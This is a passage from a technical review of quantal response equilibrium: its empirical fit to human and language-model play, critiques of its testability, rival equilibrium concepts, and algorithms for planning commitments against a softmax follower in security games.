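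Raising λ also makes a logit response less stable. When two actions have nearly equal payoffs, an error of 0.01 in the estimated payoff difference changes the probability of choosing each action by at most one percentage point at λ = 4, but by up to 76 points at λ = 400.

Sokota and colleagues tried two ways to avoid the loss of speed. One raises λ gradually while reducing the step size. The other keeps λ fixed and lets the magnet trail behind the current strategy, so that the pull towards uniform play disappears over time. Both approached Nash equilibrium in their experiments, but the convergence theorem covers neither method because it assumes that both λ and the magnet are fixed.

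## Does the model predict people? The dispute from 2000 to now

By the early 2000s, economists had fitted quantal response equilibrium to many more laboratory games than the few in the 1995 paper. Haile and colleagues list reported successes that include first-price auctions, all-pay auctions (in which losers also pay their bids), bargaining, coordination games and the traveller's dilemma. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong wrote in 2004 that the model "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash" and should replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark.

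The traveller's dilemma shows why the model impressed people. In the version that Monica Capra and colleagues ran in 1999, two players each claim between 80 and 200 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the lower claimant gets a bonus R and the higher claimant pays a penalty R. For any R above 1 cent, a player gains by undercutting the other by a cent, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 80. In the experiment, however, people claimed close to 200 when R was small and close to 80 when it was large.

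Noise explains the difference. Suppose the other player is equally likely to make any claim. Raising your own claim x by one cent then changes your expected payoff by (200 − 2R − x)/120 cents, so the best claim is 190 when R is 5, 100 when R is 50, and 80 when R is 80. A logit equilibrium extends this reasoning by having each player respond to the other's high or low claims. Capra and colleagues matched the whole pattern with a single λ.

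### Noise that can fit anything

A logit equilibrium nearly always fits better than the Nash equilibrium, because the analyst can choose λ and a very large λ gives a Nash equilibrium. Haile and colleagues examined how much these good fits prove. The general theory requires the noise on each action to average zero, but it allows the noise to be correlated across actions or to have a different distribution for each action. They found that allowing either one lets a quantal response equilibrium match any behaviour in any finite game, provided every action is played with positive probability.

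An example with two actions shows their construction. Suppose A has a payoff of 1 and B has a payoff of 2, and an experimenter sees people choose A, the worse action, 90% of the time. Let B's noise term be +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, and let A's be +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, so that both average zero. A then seems to be worth 2.5 nine times out of ten, which is more than B's 1.75 or 2.25, so the model predicts exactly the observed 90%.

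Here the two noise terms are independent but have different distributions. A second construction gives them the same distribution but makes them dependent. B's noise is uniform between −10 and 10, and A's noise is B's plus 2, wrapping round to the bottom of the range when it passes 10. A's noise is then uniform on the same interval, but it exceeds B's by 2 in 90% of draws. This is enough to overcome a payoff gap of 1, so the player again chooses A 90% of the time.

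Extending this to a game takes one more step. A player's expected payoffs depend on how often the other players choose each action, which the experimenter has observed. The analyst can therefore calculate each player's expected payoffs from the data and construct noise that matches that player's choices, one player at a time. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer payoffs from behaviour, because if noise is this unrestricted, choices from a single game contain no information about what the players want.

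Nobody fits such strange noise in practice, and Haile and colleagues accept that the usual logit rule does restrict behaviour. But they point out that it sometimes restricts behaviour less than a good fit suggests. One of the games in the 1995 paper has these payoffs for the row player, with the column player getting the negative of each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 0 | −2 |
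| A2 | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The Nash equilibrium is A3 and B3. A2 is a very bad choice if there is any real chance of B2, so the row player almost never chooses it once λ exceeds a fairly low value. Varying λ can then produce nearly any split between A1 and A3 in which A3 is at least as common. If people avoid A2, as most theories would predict, the model has one free parameter to fit the one remaining number. A close fit in this game is therefore weak evidence for the logit rule.

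### What ordinary noise rules out

The critique circulated for several years before its publication in 2008, and Goeree and colleagues replied in 2005. They agreed with the mathematics but argued that nobody should want noise that makes people prefer worse actions. Their regular quantal response equilibrium drops the noise terms and places four conditions directly on the choice rule:

- Interiority: every action has a positive probability.
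- Continuity: probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: raising an action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

The logit rule satisfies all four, and so do many other rules, but the same limits on play in the 9-and-1 game apply to all of them. In that game, p is the probability of Up, q is the probability of Left, and Up is the better action when q is above 0.1. If q is above 0.1, monotonicity makes p greater than one half. Right is then better for the column player, so q must be below one half. If q were below 0.1, the row player would choose Down more often than Up. Left would then be the better action, so q would have to be above one half, which is a contradiction. Every regular equilibrium therefore has p of at least 0.5 and q between 0.1 and 0.5,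 a range that covers a fifth of all possible combinations of p and q.

In a similar game where losing gives a payoff of −1 instead of 0, Goeree and colleagues find that only a sixth of the combinations remain possible. If the two prizes are equal, the only one left is both players choosing each action half the time. They also prove that, under any regular rule, raising the row player's prize for Up and Left must make Up more common and Left less common. Experiments by several groups agree with this prediction and contradict that of Nash equilibrium.

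The conditions rule out much less in other games. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earns a player less than defecting, so monotonicity implies only that people cooperate less than half the time. Goeree and colleagues, in 2018, called this "some empirical content, but not much". They used the same λ of 0.4 for two experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model predicts 22% cooperation, and people cooperated 20–25% of the time in later rounds. In a battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, the model predicts that players choose their less preferred action 39% of the time. They chose it 37% of the time, while the symmetric Nash equilibrium predicts 25%. Two close matches with one λ are stronger evidence than two matches with λ fitted separately to each experiment, although Goeree and colleagues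 warn that λ need not be the same across experiments.

Monotonicity holds if the noise is independent and identically distributed, or more generally if it treats the actions interchangeably. But Goeree and colleagues give a fairly natural case in which it fails. Three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and a person is much less sure of the first payoff than of the other two. With normal noise of variance 10 on the first option and 0.01 on the others, the person picks the worst option about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. (The 2005 working paper gives about half for the worst option, which is too high for these variances.) A driver might similarly try an unfamiliar road more often than a familiar one that is slightly slower than the best. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of such behaviour in games, but the example shows that monotonicity is an assumption about people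 that could be false.

### Tests that could fail

Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games while holding the noise distribution fixed. This tests the model without assuming the logit formula. Suppose a change in the game raises a player's expected payoffs for three actions from 1, 2 and 3 to 3 each, so the actions gain 2, 1 and 0. Whatever the shape of the noise distribution, the first action can't become less likely, because it gained the most, and the third can't become more likely, because it gained the least. More generally, if we rank actions by how much they gained, the combined probability of the top few can't fall.

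The logit rule makes a sharper prediction about stakes. Quadrupling every prize in the 9-and-1 game while λ stays at 1 should reduce how often players choose Up from 89% to 74%, and Left from 31% to 13%.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this kind of prediction in 2000 with asymmetric two-by-two games and found little support for the predicted effect of payoff size. Susan Laury and Charles Holt later raised the stakes in individual choices from several dollars to several hundred. Goeree and colleagues report that choices did not become less variable, and that the power version of the rule, which depends on payoff ratios, fitted better. Haile and colleagues report that a formal test in auctions also rejected a fixed noise distribution, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed λ predicted poorly across different games. Results from the traveller's dilemma, however, support the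 model.

Letting the noise grow with the stakes is an obvious fix, but it weakens part of the model's appeal. The model predicted that people make a mistake less often when they lose more by it. If noise grows in proportion to payoffs, this still holds between actions within one game, but no longer between a game with small payoffs and one with large payoffs.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also found that a single λ for both players could not fit their data, and proposed giving each player a separate λ. Goeree and colleagues show that in their two-by-two game, separate λs let the model reach every point that the four axioms allow. The same is true of the 9-and-1 game. If the row player chooses Up 60% of the time and the column player chooses Left 40% of the time, no shared λ fits, but λ = 0.135 for the row player and λ = 2.03 for the column player fit exactly.

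| Assumption | What the model allows in the 9-and-1 game |
|---|---|
| Logit, one λ for both players | A curve from p = 0.5, q = 0.5 to p = 0.5, q = 0.1 |
| Logit, a separate λ for each player | Nearly a fifth of all combinations |
| Any regular rule | The same fifth |
| Any noise with mean zero | Every combination with no zero probabilities |

With two free parameters and two observed frequencies, a good fit is uninformative, and the only remaining test is whether the data lie in the fifth of possible outcomes that the model permits. Differences in λ may also reflect some other factor. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey found in 2003 that the model with the usual noise did not fit behavior in an asymmetric matching pennies game, but that it did once they added risk aversion.

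### Noisy choice without equilibrium

Level-k models drop the equilibrium assumption that players correctly predict each other. A level-0 player chooses at random or by some simple rule, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. In a quantal level-k model, each response is noisy. In the 9-and-1 game at λ = 1, a level-1 row player who expects random play chooses Up 98% of the time, and a level-2 column player who expects this chooses Left 28% of the time. The calculation takes only a few steps and doesn't require finding a fixed point.

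Wright and Leyton-Brown compared quantal response equilibrium with level-k and related models on ten published data sets of people playing two-player games. They fitted each model to part of the data and scored it on the probability it gave to choices in the rest, so that extra parameters would not automatically improve the score. Quantal level-k was consistently the best of the established models. This supports the theory's assumption of quantal response more than its assumption of equilibrium, at least for people playing a game without practice. It doesn't show that people literally reason in levels, because the best-fitting parameter values often made little sense as descriptions of reasoning.

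The American television show *The Price Is Right* provides a test with larger prizes. In one game, three contestants take turns to spin a wheel once or twice, and the highest total that does not exceed one dollar wins. Each contestant sees the earlier results, so the best decision can be worked out by reasoning backwards from the last contestant. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Bouke Klein Teeselink and colleagues analysed more than 40 years of these decisions and found systematic departures from optimal play. An agent quantal response model explained these departures well once the researchers added limited foresight. Many contestants seemed to consider only how to beat the next person, so the first contestant tended to stop too soon. Noise alone would not produce that pattern, because a contestant who is merely noisy still takes both opponents into account.

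Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths collected a much larger data set for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024). It contains over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on these data predicted people's choices better than the leading behavioural theories, so the theories had missed regularities in the choices. The researchers then built a more interpretable model to find out what the network had learned. How precisely people responded to payoffs and how well they reasoned about the other player both depended on the game's complexity.

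That is awkward for any model with one λ per person. It is less of a problem for the logit rule itself, since an analyst can let λ fall as games become harder. But the analyst then needs a theory of what makes a game hard, which the 1995 model doesn't include.

### Rival equilibria

Evan Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium, published in 2022, moves the noise into players' beliefs about what others will do. Players choose a best response to whatever they currently believe. Their beliefs vary randomly, but must be right on average, in a suitable sense, and must follow changes in actual behaviour. In many games this predicts much the same as quantal response equilibrium, but the two differ in ways that experiments can check. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant never changes a best response, so Friedman's model predicts no effect of payoff size, which agrees with the experiment of 2000. It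 also predicts that nobody ever plays an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. The 20–25% of people who cooperated in Cooper's prisoner's dilemma are therefore evidence against it, unless they cooperated out of kindness rather than by mistake.

In 2021, Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed M equilibrium, which predicts a set of outcomes instead of a point. It requires players to choose better actions more often, as monotonicity does, and allows their beliefs to be wrong so long as the errors do not change which actions look better. In the 9-and-1 game, the set is essentially the same fifth of the combinations that the four axioms allow. M equilibrium has no λ to estimate, and Goeree and Louis report that it predicted both choices and stated beliefs well in their experiments. It may be less helpful to a leader who must choose one commitment, because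 very different responses can belong to the same set.

Models that predict about equally well can be hard to rank, even with good data. In 2008, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura compared how well five concepts predicted play in twelve two-by-two games, and ranked quantal response equilibrium fourth, ahead of only Nash equilibrium. Three years later, Christoph Brunner, Camerer and Goeree corrected errors in the analysis and found that Nash was clearly the worst and the other four were about equally good.

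*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) tests its concept on human play in the same twelve games. The concept builds on correlated equilibrium, in which an outside signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a crossing. The new concept lets each player gain a little by disobeying, up to a limit called the slack. Among the joint distributions of actions that respect these limits, it selects the one with the highest entropy. With no slack it gives a correlated equilibrium, and with enough slack it gives uniform play.

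Zhao and colleagues measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies, where zero is perfect.

| Model | Fitted parameters per game | Mean divergence, twelve human games |
|---|---|---|
| Logit equilibrium | 1 | 0.0093 |
| Correlated version, one slack | 1 | 0.0072 |
| Correlated version, one slack per player | 2 | 0.0057 |
| Correlated version, one slack per action | 4 | 0.0040 |

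Zhao and colleagues emphasise the last row, a 57% improvement over the logit equilibrium. But the models were scored on the same data used to fit their parameters, and the joint frequencies in a two-by-two game contain only three free numbers, since the four must add up to 1. A model with four slacks can easily overfit them. The fairer comparison is between the two models with one parameter, where the improvement is about 23%. Both of these models also fit very well. A divergence of 0.0093 means that the logit model gives the observed outcomes, on average, about 0.9% less probability than their actual frequencies do.

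Some of the correlation may come from pooling different groups of players rather than from coordination. The target for each game is an average over separate groups. Suppose that in half the groups Up has a frequency of 70% and Left 30%, and in the other half Up has 50% and Left 10%, with every player choosing independently. Up and Left then occur together 13% of the time in the pooled data, while independent choice at the average rates of 60% and 20% would give 12%. A model that allows correlation will fit this difference, although no player has received a signal. Testing the slacks on new groups, or on games left out of the fit, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

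### Is λ a stable trait?

If λ measured a person's general carefulness, people should have a similar λ in different games. For a rough check, the table adds McKelvey and Palfrey's two centipede games to the three games from their 1995 paper. It gives λ for payoffs measured in cents and the equivalent λ for payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Game | λ per cent | λ on a 0-to-1 payoff scale |
|---|---|---|
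| Ochs, first 16 periods | 1.85 | about 2 |
| O'Neill | 1.3 | about 12 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | 0.25 | about 3 |
| Centipede, four moves | 0.017 | about 11 |
| Centipede, six moves | 0.0061 | about 16 |

The first three use 1982 cents, but inflation is far too small to matter here. λ varies about 300-fold when payoffs are measured in cents, but only about eightfold on the common scale. People therefore seem to judge payoffs largely relative to the stakes of the game they are playing, which also fits the failure of the payoff-size prediction. An eightfold difference is still large. Someone choosing between two options that differ by a tenth of the payoff range picks the better one 55% of the time at λ = 2 and 83% of the time at λ = 16.

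Some of this variation is estimation error, but some is likely to be real. People gain experience, games differ in difficulty, and an incorrect assumption about what players want will lower the estimated λ even if they choose very precisely. The full payoff range is also a crude measure of stakes. For example, the six-move centipede game has a top prize of $25.60, but most players never get near it.

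Later papers often quote a typical range of 4 to 16 for payoffs between 0 and 1. The table suggests this is the right order of magnitude, although two of the five estimates fall below the range. Anyone who uses these numbers in a new setting has to decide which payoffs correspond to 0 and 1.

Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) had to make this decision in *Test-Time Compute Games* for customers choosing between companies that sell access to language models. In their model, a company's market share follows the logit rule, applied to the value of an answer minus its price. The values are around 0.005 dollars per query. Dividing 4 and 16 by this value gives a range of 800 to 3,200 per dollar, and they use 1,000 in their main simulations.

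The arithmetic is correct if people are as sensitive to half a cent here as laboratory players are to the whole range of prizes in a game. When two companies differ by half a cent, a customer with λ = 1,000 per dollar chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. With the λ of 1.70 per dollar from the four-move centipede game, that would fall to 50.2%. Ochs's game had the closest stakes, with payoffs that differed by about one cent per round, and its λ of 185 per dollar would give 72%.

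A better argument for the high figure is that customers rarely choose a company for one query. A business that sends a thousand queries a month compares totals of about 5 dollars, and λ = 1,000 per dollar on a single query is the same as λ = 1 per dollar on the monthly total. That value is close to the centipede estimates. Artola Velasco and colleagues also find similar results across different values of λ. Their main conclusion, that competition can push companies to use too much computation, therefore does not depend on the conversion, although a precise forecast of market shares would.

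### Fitting λ to language models

Researchers now fit the same rule to games played by language models, often to measure how rational the models are. Pechon-Elkins and Chun did this for seven models in early 2026. They later checked their results against the raw transcripts and found several ways a fitted λ can measure something other than rationality.

The first was a software problem. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software silently recorded a fixed action instead. In a bluffing game, this happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 recorded moves, so the λ published for that model described the software's default action.

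For the five models with usable answers in that game, the corrected estimates range from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. The fitting formula used payoffs from an earlier, simplified description of the game, which differ from the payoffs the models faced, so the estimates don't show that GPT-4o-mini is twice as rational as Claude Haiku 4.5. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tried a much simpler predictor, which assumes that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate. It predicted choices held out from the fit at least as well as every version of quantal response equilibrium they tested.

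The wording of the instructions also affected how often GPT-4o-mini bluffed. It bluffed in 8% of the relevant moves when the instructions used a story about claims and challenges, and in about two thirds when they described the same incentives more formally. Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 59% whichever instructions it was given. A λ fitted to GPT-4o-mini under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour under another.

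In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated in roughly 90% of valid moves, yet the best-fitting λ was zero, the value for random choice. The payoff formula mostly favoured defection, so fitting such consistent cooperation would require a negative λ, and zero was the lowest value allowed. In such a case, λ = 0 means that the analyst has the wrong payoffs or that the player isn't responding to payoffs at all.

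For language models, the fitted λ also depends on the sampling temperature. A model turns its internal scores into words by a softmax rule with a temperature that the user can set. Suppose the model's answer is a single token, and at temperature 1 it picks one action 80% of the time and another 20%. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 94% to 6%. The log-odds double, so the fitted λ doubles too, although the model's internal scores have not changed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used temperature 1 throughout, treat their estimates as summaries for that setting, and decline to compare them with human values.

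Comparing models with people requires at least the same games and payoffs. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a panel of 64,944 human choices from 451 sessions, with payoffs on the same 1-to-4 scale used for the models. Zhao and colleagues gave Selten and Chmura's twelve games to six OpenAI models from the GPT-5 series and collected 201,600 decisions. The logit equilibrium fitted these decisions far worse than it fitted people's, with a mean divergence of 0.243 against 0.0093. Those games have only mixed equilibria, so a player has to randomise at about the right rate. In a three-action game with a single pure Nash equilibrium, some pairs of GPT-5 models reached it 98–99% of the time, and a logit equilibrium with a very large λ described them almost perfectly.

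## Planning against a softmax follower, 2011 onwards

A leader who knows λ and both players' payoffs can work out how a softmax follower will respond to any commitment, and then look for the best commitment. Let x be the leader's mixed strategy, u_j(x) the follower's expected payoff from action j, and U_j(x) the leader's expected payoff when the follower chooses j. The leader picks x to maximise

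Σ P_j(x) U_j(x), where P_j(x) is the follower's logit probability of choosing j, given the payoffs u_j(x).

The solution is the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium (QSE). Security researchers began to compute it in 2011, because the attackers they planned against were people.

### Four commitments in the 9-and-1 game

Suppose the row player in the 9-and-1 game leads and commits to Up with probability p. The leader earns 9 if the players choose Up and Left, 1 if they choose Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. The follower's expected payoff is 1 − p from Left and p from Right.

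Against a perfectly rational follower, the leader can find the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) by solving one linear program for each follower action. Each program finds the best commitment that makes that action a best response, and the leader chooses the best of these commitments. Left is a best response when p is at most 0.5, and the leader then earns 9p, or at most 4.5. Right is a best response when p is at least 0.5, and the leader then earns 1 − p, or at most 0.5. The SSE is therefore p = 0.5, with a predicted payoff of 4.5.

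At p = 0.5 the follower is indifferent, so a softmax follower plays Left only half the time. The leader gets 4.5 when the follower plays Left and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 2.5. The table compares this with other commitments at λ = 1.

| Commitment | Chance of Up | Follower plays Left | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-rationality plan | 0.50 | 50% | 2.50 |
| Best commitment | 0.72 | 39% | 2.71 |
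| Logit equilibrium strategy | 0.89 | 31% | 2.59 |
| Always Up | 1.00 | 27% | 2.42 |

With the follower's probability of Left, q, held fixed, raising p adds 10q − 1 to the leader's payoff per unit of p. But raising p also lowers q, and each unit of q lost reduces that payoff by 10p − 1. At p = 0.5 the direct gain is 4 per unit of p and the indirect loss is 2, so the leader should play Up more often. At the logit equilibrium strategy the gain is 2.1 and the loss is 3.4, so the leader should play Up less often. The gain and loss are equal, at about 2.9, when p is 0.72.

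### Ties are the normal case

As in Conitzer's game, a tiny change in the leader's plan would break the tie for a perfectly rational follower but hardly affects a softmax one. At λ = 1, committing to Up with probability 0.49 earns the leader 2.48 against the softmax follower, compared with 4.41 against the rational one.

Relying on ties is a general problem with randomised commitments. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. They prove that, with probability one, there is a single best SSE commitment, and that if it is mixed, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. Zero-sum games are an exception, because all of the follower's best responses give the leader the same payoff.

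A leader who plans for a softmax follower can still approach the SSE payoff as λ grows. Rahman and colleagues prove this for any finite game in which the leader can get arbitrarily close to that payoff with commitments that leave the follower a single best response. The leader has to move away from the tie by an amount on the order of 1/λ, which may change the plan substantially. In the 9-and-1 game, the best p is 0.41 at λ = 10, earning the leader 3.25, and 0.48 at λ = 100, earning 4.26. A leader who stays at the tie, p = 0.5, earns 2.5 in both cases.

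In this game, the leader's best payoff falls from 3.40 at λ = 0.5 to 2.50 at λ = 2, then climbs towards 4.5 as λ increases further. A nearly random follower often plays Left even if the leader always plays Up, and a precise follower is easy to steer, so a moderately noisy follower is worst for the leader. Rahman and colleagues find the same pattern in a game about placing decoys on an eight-computer network, where the defender does worst at λ = 0.5.

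How much the leader loses by ignoring ties depends on how much the tied options differ for the leader. In one version of the 16-computer game, the SSE plan left the attacker indifferent between five targets. Its predicted payoff was −76.92, but it earned about −77.4 against softmax attackers. QSE plans earned 0.03 to 0.49 points more than the SSE plan for every combination of assumed and true λ tested, so the defender did not need an accurate estimate of λ. In another version, with different scores for the software flaws, the SSE plan fell about 17 points short of its prediction. The QSE plan did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse than the SSE plan against attackers who put much or all of their probability on a single best response.

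### Making mistakes cheap or expensive

A leader facing a softmax follower can also influence how often the follower makes mistakes. In the game below, from *Dinkelbach-Type Algorithm for Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Černý, Lisý and colleagues, 2020), the leader picks the row and λ is 0.5.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Top | −3, 2 | −2, 3 |
| Bottom | −2.2, −15 | −3, 2.5 |

Two perfectly rational players would choose Top and B, giving the leader −2. If the leader always plays Top against a softmax follower, the follower chooses A by mistake 38% of the time and the leader averages −2.38. The leader's best commitment is to play Bottom 15% of the time. Bottom hurts the leader when the follower chooses B, but it makes A so dangerous for the follower that the follower chooses it only about 15% of the time, which raises the leader's average to −2.26.

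A leader can sometimes gain by making the follower's mistakes more likely. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, note that the best commitment may use a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some alternative whatever the follower does. For example, in a zero-sum game, the leader's first action might give the leader −2 if the follower chooses A and 8 if the follower chooses B, while the second gives −2.2 and −2.5. At λ = 1, a leader who always plays the first action gets almost exactly −2, because B is so much worse for the follower that the follower almost never chooses it. If the leader instead plays the second, dominated action 84% of the time, the follower's expected payoffs from A and B are much closer, so the follower chooses B about a fifth of the time and the leader's average improves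 to −1.89.

In a zero-sum game, the leader's best payoff against a softmax follower is at least the Nash equilibrium payoff, because any mistake by the follower benefits the leader. This is not always true in other games. In the game in the table, the leader gets −2 in equilibrium against a rational opponent but at most −2.26 against the softmax follower.

### Quantal Nash equilibrium

Replacing one player's best response with a logit response in an ordinary equilibrium algorithm usually leads to what Milec and colleagues call a quantal Nash equilibrium (QNE), rather than the leader's optimal strategy against that follower. In a QNE, the follower gives a quantal response to the leader's strategy, and the leader gives a best response to the follower's resulting probabilities, treating them as fixed. The leader therefore accounts for the direct effect of changing strategy but ignores the indirect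 effect through the follower's changed probabilities.

In the 9-and-1 game at λ = 1, the follower plays Left often enough, whatever the leader's strategy, to make Up the leader's best response, so the only QNE strategy is to play Up every time. It earns 2.42, less than the 2.50 from the Nash strategy of p = 0.5. The gap widens as the follower becomes more precise.

| λ | Best commitment, chance of Up | Leader earns | QNE strategy, chance of Up | Leader earns |
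|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.40 | 1.00 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 2.71 | 1.00 | 2.42 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 2.56 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 3.25 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 4.26 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

Once λ exceeds about 2.2, the leader in a QNE randomises. It is willing to do so only if the follower plays Left exactly 10% of the time, because both of the leader's actions then give an expected payoff of 0.9. At λ = 100, lowering the probability of Up from 0.51 to 0.48 would raise the leader's payoff from 0.90 to 4.26. The leader in a QNE has no reason to make this change, because it would gain nothing with the follower's probabilities held fixed.

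The possible loss is smaller in zero-sum games, where a best response to any fixed behaviour earns at least the Nash equilibrium payoff. However, Milec and colleagues prove that for every λ there is a zero-sum game in which the QNE strategy earns less against the softmax follower than the only Nash strategy does. In their example, at λ = 1, the QNE strategy earns 1.6366 and the Nash strategy earns 1.6438. In their experiments with random zero-sum games, the QNE strategy usually earned more than the Nash strategy.

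### Why the leader's problem is hard

Written out in full, the leader's payoff is a fraction:

Σ exp(λu_j(x)) U_j(x) / Σ exp(λu_j(x)).

The leader's strategy appears in every exponential, in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax formula. As a result, the leader's payoff is not concave in general, so a strategy that no small change can improve may still be far from the best one. This problem does not arise in the 9-and-1 game, where the leader's payoff has only one peak as p varies.

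Milec and colleagues give a zero-sum game with two leader actions and four follower actions where the graph has three peaks at λ = 0.92. The middle peak, at p = 0.5, has a value of −4.484, and the other two, at about 0.12 and 0.88, have a value of −4.476. The difference is small, but a search that starts near the middle will stop at the lower, middle peak. Černý and colleagues construct zero-sum games with a follower who undervalues gains, in which the number of peaks seems to grow in step with the number of follower actions. They checked this numerically for up to 100 actions but did not prove it.

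The linear programs for the SSE avoid this difficulty by assuming which action the follower will take, which makes the leader's payoff linear in x. A softmax follower takes every action with some probability, so the problem can't be split into one linear program per follower action. According to *Responding to Promises* (2024), no known polynomial-time algorithm finds the best commitment in general games, even with a single quantal follower.

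### BRQR and PASAQ

The first algorithms were for security games, in which a defender spreads a limited number of guards over several targets and an attacker chooses one target. In 2011 Rong Yang and colleagues introduced BRQR, short for "best response to quantal response". It starts from a random plan and improves it step by step until no small change helps. It repeats this from many random plans and keeps the best result. The method is simple, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best possible plan.

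A year later, Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, replaced this with a binary search on the value of the best plan. For any guess r, they ask whether some plan earns at least r. Dividing by Z does not change the sign of a sum, so the answer is yes exactly when some plan x satisfies

Σ exp(λu_j(x)) (U_j(x) − r) ≥ 0.

This condition no longer contains a fraction. In the 9-and-1 game at λ = 1, the weights are exp(1 − p) for Left and exp(p) for Right. For a guess of r = 2.6, setting p = 0.72 makes the sum 1.323 × 3.88 − 2.054 × 2.32, or about 0.37, so the leader can earn at least 2.6. For r = 2.8, the sum is negative for every p, so the best payoff lies between 2.6 and 2.8, and the next guess is 2.7. Each guess halves the interval, so eleven guesses narrow a range of 20 to about 0.01.

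The remaining step is to maximise the sum for each guess. This is easier in security games because the attacker's payoff from a target depends only on x_i, the probability that a guard covers that target. The sum therefore has a separate term for each target, and the terms are linked only through the total number of guards.

Yang and colleagues use this in an algorithm called GOSAQ. Let β_i be λ times the amount the attacker loses if target i turns out to be guarded. Replacing x_i with y_i = exp(−β_i x_i) turns the task into minimising a combination of terms in y_i and y_i ln y_i, which is convex. Every local minimum of a convex problem is a global minimum, so standard software can find it, and GOSAQ reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

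The substitution no longer gives a convex problem when guards cannot combine targets freely. For example, an air marshal who flies from A to B cannot then board a flight from C to D. Such restrictions are linear in the x_i but not in the y_i.

PASAQ, the second algorithm in the same paper, keeps the x_i and approximates the curves instead. It divides the range of each x_i into K equal pieces and replaces exp(−β_i x_i) and x_i exp(−β_i x_i) with straight lines on each piece. For a target with β = 7.6, the approximation to the first curve is off by 0.14 in the middle of the first piece when K = 5, and by 0.05 when K = 10. Yes-or-no variables ensure that the solver fills the pieces in order, which makes each step a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that commercial software handles well. Scheduling restrictions can be added as linear constraints.

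Yang and colleagues prove that the plan from PASAQ falls short of the best possible payoff by at most

2C₁/K + (C₂ + 1)ε,

where ε is the width at which the binary search stops, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the payoffs and λ. The error therefore shrinks to zero with more pieces and a finer search. But the constants contain exponentials of λ times the payoffs. For the payoffs between −10 and 10 and the λ of 0.76 in the paper's own experiments, C₂ can exceed 3 billion, so the bound says nothing useful about how many pieces are enough.

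In the experiments, PASAQ's plans were almost as good as GOSAQ's when PASAQ used ten or more pieces. BRQR's plans were the worst and deteriorated as the number of targets grew, and raising the number of starting points from 20 to 100 hardly helped. Without scheduling restrictions, GOSAQ and PASAQ took about the same time, and both ran much faster than BRQR with 100 starts. With restrictions, GOSAQ's running time grew exponentially, while PASAQ solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 feasible guard assignments in under four minutes.

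### From security games to any one-shot game

In an ordinary game, the follower's payoff from each action depends on the leader's whole mixed strategy, so the sum no longer separates. A grid over all mixed strategies needs exponentially many cells, and the one Černý and colleagues tried could not handle more than five leader actions.

This method keeps the binary search, a case of Werner Dinkelbach's 1967 general method for optimizing fractions, but changes the unknowns to the follower's expected payoffs, one for each follower action. If the game is zero-sum, or the leader's payoffs under each follower action are a constant multiple of the follower's, each term of the sum depends on a single unknown and straight-line pieces work as before. The error bound now shrinks with the square of the number of pieces. In other games the sum contains products of two unknowns, which the method has to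 relax, and part of the error remains however many pieces it uses.

Černý and colleagues tested the method on random games with up to 7,500 leader actions and 50 follower actions. In the easier games, it ran up to 25 times as fast as a single run of gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the plan in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. With the exponential rule, gradient ascent did not come within 1% of the method's solution even after 20 runs from different starting points. In the harder games, the method was faster still, but its plans were often worse than those from gradient ascent, by up to 12%.

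Restarts are still adequate for small games. For their 16-computer network, Rahman and colleagues ran 50 local searches in under a second, and the best payoff differed by at most 0.01 between repeated runs. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) also runs local searches from random starting points, but it smooths the follower's response with noise only to give the leader a gradient, not to model the follower's behaviour. Its algorithm then scores each finished plan against the unsmoothed follower and keeps the best.

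### Games played in stages

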